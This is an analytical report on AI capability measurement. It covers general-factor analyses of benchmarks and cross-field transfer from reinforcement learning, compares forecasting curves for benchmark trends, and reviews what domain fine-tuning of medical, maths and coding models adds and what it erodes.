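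The component analysis adds little information beyond the correlations themselves. If every pair among K benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component would explain (1 + (K − 1)r) / K of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, with scores on the same 12 benchmarks run by Artificial Analysis. The average correlation was 0.79, for which the formula gives 81%, and the first component explained 79.4%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which used data from the same testing firm, found a general factor that explained 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 models. Burnham's figure of one half may be lower because his benchmarks cover more kinds of task, including video, computer use and a factory-building game. If so, the share depends partly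 on which benchmarks a researcher includes.

Two of these researchers tried to remove the effect of release date. They fitted a trend in release date to each benchmark, subtracted it, and analysed how much better or worse each model did than others of its time. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the 95% interval for the drop is wide, from −5.3 to 32.7 points. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did the same for 19 models and five benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. So a model that is unusually good for its date in one area tends to be unusually good in others too. Subtracting the trend also removes real progress, as Zhu points out, so the remaining share is not a clean measure of how general that progress was.

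Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% for models from September 2024 onwards. The evidence for a decline is thin, because the second figure is based on only four models and the share stayed above 90% throughout when Krakauer instead added models to one growing sample.

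Most of these benchmarks test mathematics, code and exam knowledge, so a high correlation among them is weak evidence about accounting or nursing. Zhu's data are the most relevant to such work, because four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid work or multi-step tool use, including GDPval (OpenAI's test of professional tasks) and a simulated banking service. When Zhu predicted each of the four from the other 11, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three separate factors explained 81%. The extra four points may be real, but they disappeared when Zhu switched to a different family of prediction methods. The four benchmarks also did not form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. A general index therefore predicts most of the variation in scores on work-like tests, at least on tests that developers know about and may train for.

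### What the second component shows

The second component in Burnham's analysis puts high positive weights on tests of agents, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights on the video test VideoMME (−0.35), the visual test VPCT (−0.28) and FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). Burnham first took high values to mean that a model was good at agent tasks, bad at vision and perhaps bad at maths, and a colleague told him that this described Claude. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Claude models, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

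The component is statistically weak, but it fits Anthropic's apparent priorities. The company concentrated on coding agents, and without a similar effort in advanced mathematics, its models were not exceptional at it. The pattern was still visible in Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), where Claude models of most generations scored higher on software engineering than their general index predicted. The maths gap may be narrowing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their general index in maths.

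That comparison uses versions of the ECI for single fields. These versions, described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimate only a model's capability, using its scores in that field. A model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on maths tests as one would expect of a model with a general index of 160.

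Epoch AI publishes versions of the ECI for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, but it acknowledges that they cannot show that one field is improving faster than another, which is what a buyer of specialists most wants to know. In the ECI's formula, ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is the score, rises by the slope α for each unit of capability. If scores on maths benchmarks climb twice as steeply as scores elsewhere, the general fit gives those benchmarks twice the slope. Dividing by the slope then removes the difference, and maths appears to advance at the same pace as everything else. The field versions can show only differences between models, such as Claude's lean towards code.

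### The "deep" and "contingent" readings

Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" reading, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" reading, a model's abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but scores still rise together because customers want models that do many things and developers pay for all of them. Early large language models fit the deep reading, since they were trained only to predict web text and beat specialised systems on one language task after another. DeepMind's AlphaGo fits the contingent reading, since it was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else.

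If general models improve even in obscure fields, a specialist model in an obscure field has no more protection from them than one in a popular field. Its owner can still benefit by rebuilding it on a newer base model, which will also have improved in that field. The specialist's advantage can last if it comes from something general ability does not supply, such as private records or a firm's own standards.

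Under the contingent reading, a specialist's lead lasts as long as developers of general models neglect its field, so the size of the market matters more than the difficulty of the work. Rebuilding on a newer base model may then help much less. In Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Burnham suggests that developers of open-weight models may spend their smaller budgets on a few central areas, such as coding, and neglect many other economically valuable ones. Most specialists start from open-weight models. If he is right, these models trail closed ones in the neglected fields by more than the usual estimate of some months.

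Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent reading because of Claudiness, but he calls the evidence weak and still treated the question as open in August 2026. A good test would be a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer has trained for. If scores on it closely followed the general index, that would favour the deep reading. Such a benchmark is hard to find because outsiders do not know what the training data contain. Burnham also suspects a selection effect, in which tests that the best models fail attract more attention than tests they pass.

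Some results come close to this test. Models have improved on an Epoch AI benchmark of puzzles from a game whose name is kept secret, although developers are unlikely to have trained them on that game. On MirrorCode, where models write large software packages from scratch, they do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. Both results count against the strict contingent reading. But in both cases, reasoning skill learned elsewhere applies fairly directly, and the results do not show what happens in work where nobody can easily check the answer.

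### Does training in one field carry over to others?

Experiments can address the question more directly than score tables, because the researchers know what they trained the model on. Recent experiments mostly use reinforcement learning.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the small open model Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. One copy trained on competition maths, and a program checked its answers. Another trained on questions from many fields, mostly scientific, and a small model checked the answers. A third trained on ordinary chat requests with no correct answer, and a reward model, a network trained on human preferences, scored each response. The table gives percentage scores on maths (MATH500), code (HumanEval), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2).

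| Training | Maths | Code | Science | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Maths, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Many fields, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 35.1 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

Training on maths raised the code score by 24 points, although the maths prompts contained almost no programming. Conversation also improved, but only to about half the level that chat training reached. More maths data would probably not have closed that gap, because a model that other researchers trained on 46 times as many checked questions did no better on conversation (30.3%). Science did not improve. These results come from a raw base model with a lot of easy improvement available. The leading general models already have gains of that kind, so transfer between fields may be smaller for them.

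Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that whether training in one field helps in others also depends on the model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many tasks in other fields one got better while the other got worse. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle, Qwen's success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and Gemma's fell. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not help on every task.

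Their explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. When they compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after the maths training, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In a simplified mathematical model, they show that training keeps the strategies that the practice problems reward most, in their old proportions, and drops the others. Suppose a model would choose strategy A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10% on a new problem, and maths practice has rewarded B and C. It now picks B 30/40 = 75% of the time and C 25%. If only B solves the new problem, its chance of choosing the right strategy has risen from 30% to 75%. If only A solves it, the chance has fallen from 60% to zero. Maths training can therefore have a large effect on other problems, for better or worse. The simplified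 model assumes a fixed list of strategies, but 12.7% of Qwen's responses after training used a strategy that had not appeared in its 16 earlier attempts at the same question.

Transfer between fields can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) describes training small models to pick the best of several candidate solutions. Training on maths improved their choices on code, but training on code helped little on maths. One likely reason is that unit tests sometimes pass faulty programs and fail correct ones, so they are a noisier signal than checking a mathematical answer.

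Neither of Burnham's readings fully fits these results. Training on one field improves others, sometimes by a lot, but the gain is weakest where the new task requires different knowledge or a different standard for a good answer. General progress in maths and code is therefore less likely to remove a specialist model's advantage in such a field. The experiments all used small models and short training runs, so they show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size at a leading laboratory.

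### What developers pay for

The large developers do not appear to rely only on gains in one field carrying over to others. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at leading laboratories, smaller ones and start-ups that sell training tasks. These tasks often run inside a simulated workplace, called an environment. For example, a model might have to find the five-year growth rates of a list of companies in a copy of a Bloomberg terminal. Maths and coding tasks came first, but the interviewees now see strong growth in office tasks such as filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records. One founder said that maths tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities, which is a reason to buy tasks in the other fields directly.

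According to the same interviews, most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, with rare ones at $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic was considering spending more than $1 billion on environments over the next year.

Professionals supply much of the training material. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters advertise that rate for attorneys, and firms such as Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI laboratories to teach and grade models. ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on these workers, reports that about 30,000 professionals work through Mercor each week. On one project, several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask, then ideal answers, then a detailed list of what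 made each answer ideal. The article explains that developers need these experts because software can automatically check code but not a financial analysis or an advertisement. Developers have paid billions of dollars in total for experts to write criteria for judging such work. Chinese laboratories also use US data firms. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with these firms, a figure that covers more than training environments.

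This spending is better evidence for the contingent reading than Claudiness is. If every gain in maths also improved legal skill, companies would have little reason to pay lawyers $400 an hour. Burnham notes that the spending does not settle the matter, because a developer might buy tasks in many fields and find that each one also improves the others. The sums are also small next to the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. A developer with that budget may buy tasks in a field even if they add only a little to what the model would have learned anyway.

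Model developers are in the best position to find out. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that they have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy and to run ablations, in which they train with and without a batch of data and compare the results. They have blacklisted some suppliers as a result. If developers published these ablations by field, readers could see how much of a general model's legal or medical skill comes from legal or medical training.

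To the extent that developers pay for data field by field, a "general" model is partly a collection of specialists in one set of weights, and a company that trains its own specialist is competing with a larger buyer of the same kind of data. Entering a field costs that buyer relatively little. At $2,000 each, about 1,750 tasks, the number Harvey used for Tenet, would cost $3.5 million. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, which builds such tasks, that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, which would add $4.2 million. The total of $7.7 million is less than 1% of the budget that Anthropic reportedly discussed, though good legal tasks may cost more than the usual range. Law, medicine and finance can easily justify this expense, but a trade with a few thousand practitioners may not. Outside developers also can't buy tasks that depend on one firm's unwritten standards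 unless the firm agrees to sell them.

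## How far ahead can benchmark trends be forecast?

A company that starts building a specialist model today will probably use it for a year or two after launch. To judge whether the work is worthwhile, it has to estimate how well general models will score on its field's tasks during that time. Forecasts of overall capability have held up reasonably well for six months to a year, and when they missed they were usually too low. Forecasts two years ahead depend heavily on which curve the forecaster chooses, and forecasts for a single field are even less reliable.

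### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested eight ways of extending a trend on four measures of capability. These were the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale (so that each doubling counts equally), an index of hard maths benchmarks including FrontierMath, and a measure from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, a model writes code for machine-learning problems, with five attempts to submit a working version and no outside tools.

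The slowest-growing of the eight curves was a single straight line. Another used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A third was a line that could bend once, at whatever point best fit the data. The other five steepened over time, and the most extreme, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date.

More flexible curves nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI tested each curve on data it had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it first fitted all eight curves to models released up to June 2024, extended them, and compared the predictions with later models' scores. It then added the next model to the fitting data and repeated this until the data ran out. It measured each curve's accuracy by the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. If a curve predicts 150 and 152 for two models that then score 150 and 155, the error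 is √((0 + 9) / 2) = 2.1 points. Epoch AI had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on models released within six months of the cut-off.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) illustrates why a test on unseen data matters. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, the last from November 2025. Its mean squared error on those models was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. The S-curve grew fastest on June 6, 2025, and a curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the moment of fastest growth. METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5, released on either side of that date, imply a ceiling of roughly three to five hours. By November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours. Ge and colleagues had said that they were not offering a rigorous forecast and wanted to show how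 fragile the exponential one was. Their curve had one more parameter than METR's and fit the past far better, but it predicted the following year much less accurately.

In Epoch AI's test, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed reinforcement learning at tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

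Epoch AI cautions that the three accelerating measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where software can check answers, and that caution applies here too. WeirdML also involves writing code, so the faster trend did not hold for every kind of programming task. For a planner in law or nursing, the slower of the two trends may be the relevant one.

The winning curve also benefits from hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 had no reasoning models to fit the second line to, and could not have known that a second line would be needed. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to their data in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models.

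Several of the steepening curves did almost as well as the winner on individual measures, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. The choice of curve matters little over six months but a good deal over two years. Suppose an index stands at 150 and is rising by 14 points a year. After six months, a straight line gives 157 and a gently steepening curve, 150 + 14t + 3t² with t in years, gives 157.75. A single model's ECI score is uncertain by about three points either way, so the two forecasts would be indistinguishable. After two years they give 178 and 190, a gap of nearly a year's progress. Epoch AI's longest test horizon was 12 months, so its results don't directly show which curve to trust at 24.

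### A forecast for October 2028

Ho and colleagues published a longer forecast with enough detail to check. In late 2025 they extended their trend of 0.55 capability units a year by three years and arrived at a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. To give that number some meaning they converted it to a time horizon, using a formula fitted to models that METR had also measured:

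time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For October 2028 they reported a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The 17 weeks in the forecast are calendar weeks of 168 hours, so they amount to 2,856 hours, or about 71 working weeks of 40 hours. The formula gives exp(5.20) = 181 for GPT-5, which must be in minutes, since METR's measurements for that model were 138 and 214 minutes. The interval for the yearly pace, 0.45 to 0.67 units, puts capability in October 2028 between 2.65 + 3 × 0.45 = 4.00 and 2.65 + 3 × 0.67 = 4.66. The formula converts these to 439 and 5,019 hours, which match the forecast's range of 2.6 to 30 weeks only if a week has 168 hours.

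The central figure of 17 weeks also doesn't quite match its capability of 4.4, which gives 1,923 hours, or 11.4 calendar weeks. Reaching 17 weeks would need a capability of about 4.5. The formula is exponential, so small differences in capability become large differences in hours. Ho and colleagues also fitted a line with one bend to the same history, with a slope of 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Extending each of these slopes instead of the average gives time horizons that differ by a factor of about forty.

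| Assumption | Capability in October 2028 | Time horizon (hours) | Working weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace before April 2024 (0.35 a year) | 3.71 | 150 | 4 |
| Low end of Ho and colleagues' interval | 4.00 | 439 | 11 |
| Ho and colleagues' central capability | 4.40 | 1,923 | 48 |
| High end of their interval | 4.66 | 5,019 | 125 |
| Pace after April 2024 (0.69 a year) | 4.72 | 6,200 | 155 |
| METR's November 2026 trend, extended | – | 2,260 | 57 |

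The last row projects 23 months ahead from the 27 hours and 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. The result is close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate. Ho and colleagues' forecast has also done well so far. A line that starts at 2.65 in October 2025 and rises by 0.55 a year reaches about 3.25 in November 2026, which the formula converts to about 27 hours, the same as METR's figure. Some of that agreement must be luck, because METR changed its tasks in the meantime and its measurements are rough.

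Errors in the time horizons affect forecasts less than one might expect. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 would shift the date at which models reach a given level by only about four months. The post did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

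Nobody is likely to verify the 2028 figure by METR's method, since that would mean paying skilled people for about a year of work on each task. Benchmarks also differ from ordinary work, and Naam found the gap to be wide and growing.

Ho and colleagues call their extrapolation naive because it ignores what drives the trend. They say it could fail if growth in computing power slows or if AI speeds up AI research. There is now some evidence for the second. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports the estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, and according to Mowshowitz it attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing research. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine the case properly. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible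 interpretations. If the finding is right, the straight-line forecast to 2028 is too low.

A forecaster could watch for a change of pace and redraw the trend line. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting such changes in simulations. When every model in the simulation sped up, the method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no change, so a planner who revised a budget at every signal would often do so unnecessarily.

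### How past forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

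Todd's own forecasts were too low as well. In August 2025, on the LEAP forecasting panel, he estimated that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, and models reached 53% a year early. His forecast for time horizons was more accurate. Most forecasters expected models to manage three-hour tasks at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, which happened in April, whereas Todd's forecast of six hours looked on track in October.

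Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in equal steps. On an S-curve, the log-odds of a score s, ln(s / (1 − s)), rise steadily instead. Going from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 and from 10% to 20% adds 0.81, but from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next time will therefore guess far too low.

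Even with the right curve, the forecast would have depended heavily on the starting point. FrontierMath's best score was about 41% at the end of 2025. A year earlier it had been 2%, rising to 24% when OpenAI announced o3's result. Extending the log-odds in a straight line to September 2026 predicts 91% if the line starts from 2%, but 55% if it starts from 24%. The actual score was 94%, partly on a corrected set of problems. The forecast from 2% was far closer, but nothing in the scores at the end of 2025 showed which starting point to use.

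An earlier exercise had more mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. Four of the benchmarks are scored as percentages. The fifth, RE-Bench, contains open-ended machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 matches the level of human experts.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
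|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The forecasters were not typical, since the organisers recruited them mainly through an AI newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That probably explains why they did better than the groups in Todd's review. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was higher than the figure Todd gave, months later, for the end of 2026.

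The forecasts missed for different reasons on each benchmark. Some respondents thought developers would avoid reporting high Cybench scores because strong hacking ability would attract scrutiny. Many expected SWE-bench Verified scores to climb quickly to about 90%, since benchmarks tend to saturate soon after scores start rising steeply. The AI Futures Project had made a similar mistake in *AI 2027*, its scenario of very rapid progress. It forecast 85% for mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to its own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, putting the error rate at 5 to 10%. OpenAI later found flawed tests in more than half of the problems it checked, which makes a lower ceiling on scores more plausible.

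Forecasters can also declare a forecast wrong too early. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March the best model had reached about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure was 27 hours, only a little above her original median, though it was measured on different tasks.

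### Why one field is harder to forecast than the index

The ECI draws on dozens of benchmarks, but a forecast for one field may have to rely on one or two. Ho and colleagues tried to predict time horizons from single benchmarks and from their combined scale. The combined scale explained 85% of the variation in time horizons among models. They could not test 20 of the 38 benchmarks individually because fewer than five models had both a benchmark score and a time horizon. Among the other 18, the median benchmark explained 62%, and SWE-bench Verified was worse than no predictor at all. A benchmark for a profession is likely to be less useful for prediction than most of these, because few people outside the field run it.

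Forecasts also depend on where the scores fall on the S-curve. Suppose the best general model completes four of 200 tasks (2%) on a hypothetical legal benchmark in January and eight (4%) in July. If the log-odds keep rising at that rate, the forecast for 18 months after July is 26%. But with 200 tasks, chance can easily shift scores this low by about a percentage point. If the January score was one standard error too high and the July score one too low, the same calculation gives 91%. With the errors reversed, it gives 2%.

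| Two scores, six months apart | Forecast 18 months later | If both scores are off by one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, then 4% | 26% | 2% to 91% |
| 40%, then 58% | 92% | 82% to 97% |

The second row has the same number of tasks and almost the same rise in log-odds, but its forecast is usable because the scores are on the steep part of the curve. A firm is most likely to consider a specialist when general models still do badly at its work, which is when their scores are least useful for forecasting. If the firm waits for a better forecast, general models will already be about halfway up the curve.

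The problem is worse if scores do not start on the S-curve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a curve in which accuracy stays flat at a floor until an "emergence point" and then rises. Before that point, a series of zeros is compatible with a breakthrough next year or in ten years. The paper gives models hints so that smaller ones score above the floor, then uses those results to predict how larger ones will do without hints. A firm could similarly record how much help a general model needs to complete the firm's tasks, since the amount can fall while the unaided score stays at zero. However, the paper tests this method across models of different sizes within one family, and new generations differ in more than size.

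Forecasts can also go wrong near the top of the curve. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tracked a model's accuracy on HellaSwag, an older test of commonsense reasoning, during training. An S-curve fitted to the first 80,000 training steps matched those steps well but was about 11 percentage points too high by step 1.4 million. On WinoGrande, the same kind of curve was only two points too low. These forecasts cover one training run, where the method and data are far more stable than between generations of commercial models.

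Trend lines also can't predict which fields developers will choose to work on. The ECI averages over those choices, so if a company moves its effort from maths to law, legal scores may jump while the index stays the same. The effect may be smaller than this suggests. Ho and colleagues compared recent benchmarks that leading developers had reported in their announcements with others that none had reported. Models were only 0.12 capability units stronger on the reported ones, a difference that equals less than three months of progress and was not statistically significant. But the unreported benchmarks included games, geography from photographs and creative writing, and none resembled a profession with its own private documents. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, likewise reports that nobody knows how far the gains METR measured on tasks that software can check will carry over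 to work where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

For a single field, Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating the field's own benchmark may be better than converting a forecast of general capability into a score. That advice suits fields such as programming, which have years of scores. A firm whose tasks have no public benchmark has to build its own record by running each new general model on the same private test. At the leading companies' current pace of release, it could collect half a dozen scores within a year.

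## What does fine-tuning add to a model, and what does it damage?

A specialist's lead depends on how much its extra training added and how fast general models improve. Studies that compare a tuned model with the model it started from, or with a general version built on the same pretrained weights, often find large gains on narrow tasks with a fixed kind of answer but only small gains on tests of knowledge. Tuning also tends to weaken general skills, especially the ability to follow instructions.

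### What further training can change

Training on text from one field can improve a model's recall of facts, mainly those repeated across many training documents. A few thousand question-and-answer pairs add little such knowledge, because most facts appear in them once or not at all. Repeated exposure also improves a model's use of the field's vocabulary. In a medical record, "tears" may mean ruptures in muscle tissue, and a model trained on many records is more likely to continue the text with that meaning.

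Output format is easier to teach. If every training example ends with a single letter, each one reinforces the same habit, so the model needs few examples to learn it.

Training can also move the threshold between categories. Suppose a model gives each word a score m and classifies it as medical jargon with probability σ(m), where σ is the S-shaped function from Ho and colleagues' benchmark formula. It gives "hydromyelia" a score of 3 and "tablet" a score of −0.5. If training on medical text adds 2 to every score, the probability that the model classifies "tablet" as jargon rises from 38% to 82%, although the model has learned nothing new about the word. Whether that helps depends on where the user wants the threshold. A firm with its own idea of which news matters to investors, such as Bridgewater, could gain a lot from moving it.

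Finally, training can change how a model works through a task, such as which checks it makes and in what order. Reinforcement learning does this mostly by making the model use some of its existing strategies more often, as Cheng and colleagues found with maths.

A test score combines all of these changes. A ten-point gain on a medical exam may mean that fine-tuning added medical knowledge, or only that it put the model's answers in the format the grading software expects. The difference matters to a buyer because a better prompt can often fix the format of a general model's answers without fine-tuning.

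### Medical models and their general siblings

Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, examined the change in the weights directly. They subtract the pretrained weights from the tuned ones and call the difference a tuning vector:

T = θ_tuned − θ_pretrained

The study covered eight models from three families. The Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families each included a pretrained model, a general version tuned to follow instructions, and a medical version called Aloe. The Phi-3.5 family has no public pretrained model, so its medical version, MediPhi, started from the general version.

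When Tanwar and colleagues ran biomedical articles through the models, the tuned and pretrained versions in each family activated almost the same internal units, and their weights were very similar. Tuning had changed only a small part of each model. In the attention layers, which control how each word draws on the words around it, tuning mostly strengthened patterns the pretrained model already had. Most of the new patterns appeared in the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. The team concludes that new domain knowledge enters there, though the location of a change does not show what the model learned.

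They also tested the models on ten medical datasets. The table gives the average accuracy of the general and medical versions, followed by the medical version's gain on BioRed and its average gain on three sets of medical questions (CareQA, MedMCQA and MedQA). In BioRed, a model labels relations between things such as genes and diseases in research abstracts.

| Family | General version | Medical version | Gain | Gain on BioRed | Gain on medical questions |
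|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.5% | 72.4% | +3.0 | +18.6 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.3% | 80.2% | +1.9 | +5.0 | +2.4 |
| Phi-3.5 | 78.9% | 79.3% | +0.5 | +3.8 | −1.9 |

The overall gains are small, and they are uncertain because the other six datasets seem to be tiny. Their scores move in steps that imply 11 to 31 questions each, so one answer can shift a score by three to nine points. Only the BioRed gain is clear in all three families, which would make sense if medical tuning mainly taught the models a labelling scheme and added few facts.

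The paper's most dramatic result also seems to be about format. When Tanwar and colleagues subtracted the tuning vector from the medical Llama model, its average accuracy fell from 72.4% to 25.3%. But subtracting the vector should give back the pretrained Llama, which scored 69.5% when the team tested it separately. The prompt is the likely explanation, because the team prompted the model without the vector the same way as the medical one, and the share of answers in a valid format fell from 99.6% to 54.7%. In the other two model families, the models without the vector scored within a point of the pretrained ones.

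Answer format also complicates comparisons between fields. A maths-tuned Qwen model averaged 14.6% on the medical tests, against 80.2% for the medical model. It scored 0.2% on MedQA, far worse than random guessing, so it must usually have failed to give an answer the software could read. On maths, the medical model scored 46.7% against the maths model's 60.7%, a gap that is easier to interpret as a difference in skill.

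Medical tuning also did some damage. When prompted to put its reasoning between special markers, the general Qwen model did so in 99.3% of its answers and the medical one in 0.6%. In the Llama family, the medical version followed this instruction more often than the general one, but its written answers overlapped less with the reference texts.

### Jargon and overconfidence

Vocabulary is one of the things people most expect medical tuning to improve. In September 2026, Keng and Sun's *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* tested this by comparing Meta's general Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version tuned on medical text. They built two tests from health records. In one, the model is given a term in context and picks its definition from five similar options. In the other, it decides whether a word is jargon in context, meaning a layperson would probably not understand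 it. Half of the words in that test are jargon.

| | Choosing the definition (1,495 questions) | Identifying jargon (2,990 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 76.1% (73.8–78.2) | 58.8% (57.0–60.6) |
| UltraMedical | 74.1% (71.8–76.3) | 53.1% (51.3–54.9) |
| Random guessing | 20% | 50% |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The gap on definitions could be due to chance, but the gap on identification is too large for that. There were 368 words that only the general model got right and 197 that only UltraMedical got right.

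These errors show that UltraMedical's threshold for calling a word jargon has dropped. In 367 of the 368 cases, it labeled an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", as jargon. Of the general model's 197 errors, 196 were jargon terms that it took for ordinary words. UltraMedical was also more confident when it was wrong. Its average margin between the two answers was 3.04, which corresponds to a probability of about 95%, against 1.64, or about 84%, for the general model. This overconfidence is a problem when people check only the answers that the model is unsure of.

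Keng and Sun then divided each model's output into the contributions of its components. Largely the same components carried the vocabulary knowledge in both models, but UltraMedical gave more weight to those that favoured the answer "jargon". After they re-estimated the components' weights on 1,200 examples, UltraMedical's identification score rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, and the general model's fell by a point.

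The study covers only one pair of models, and Keng and Sun could not separate the effect of medical tuning from the particular data and methods that UltraMedical's developers used. They tried to train a controlled version, but the results were too unreliable to use. Their finding is good evidence that a model labeled as medical does not necessarily have a better medical vocabulary, but it is weak evidence about medical tuning in general.

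### Forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of abilities that a model had before further training. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 19 pairs of models, each a parent and a version of it trained by supervised fine-tuning. Eight of the tuned models specialised in maths, eight in coding and three in estimating the nutritional content of meals from descriptions.

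| Ability | Parent | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Maths models: competition maths (AIME 2024) | 11.3% | 56.0% |
| Maths models: following instructions (IFEval) | 71.3% | 52.7% |
| Coding models: programming (LiveCodeBench) | 20.1% | 55.5% |
| Coding models: following instructions (IFEval) | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| Nutrition models: average error (lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 |
| Nutrition models: answering in the user's language | 77.3% | 1.9% |
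| Nutrition models: recognising input that isn't food | 98.8% | 22.6% |

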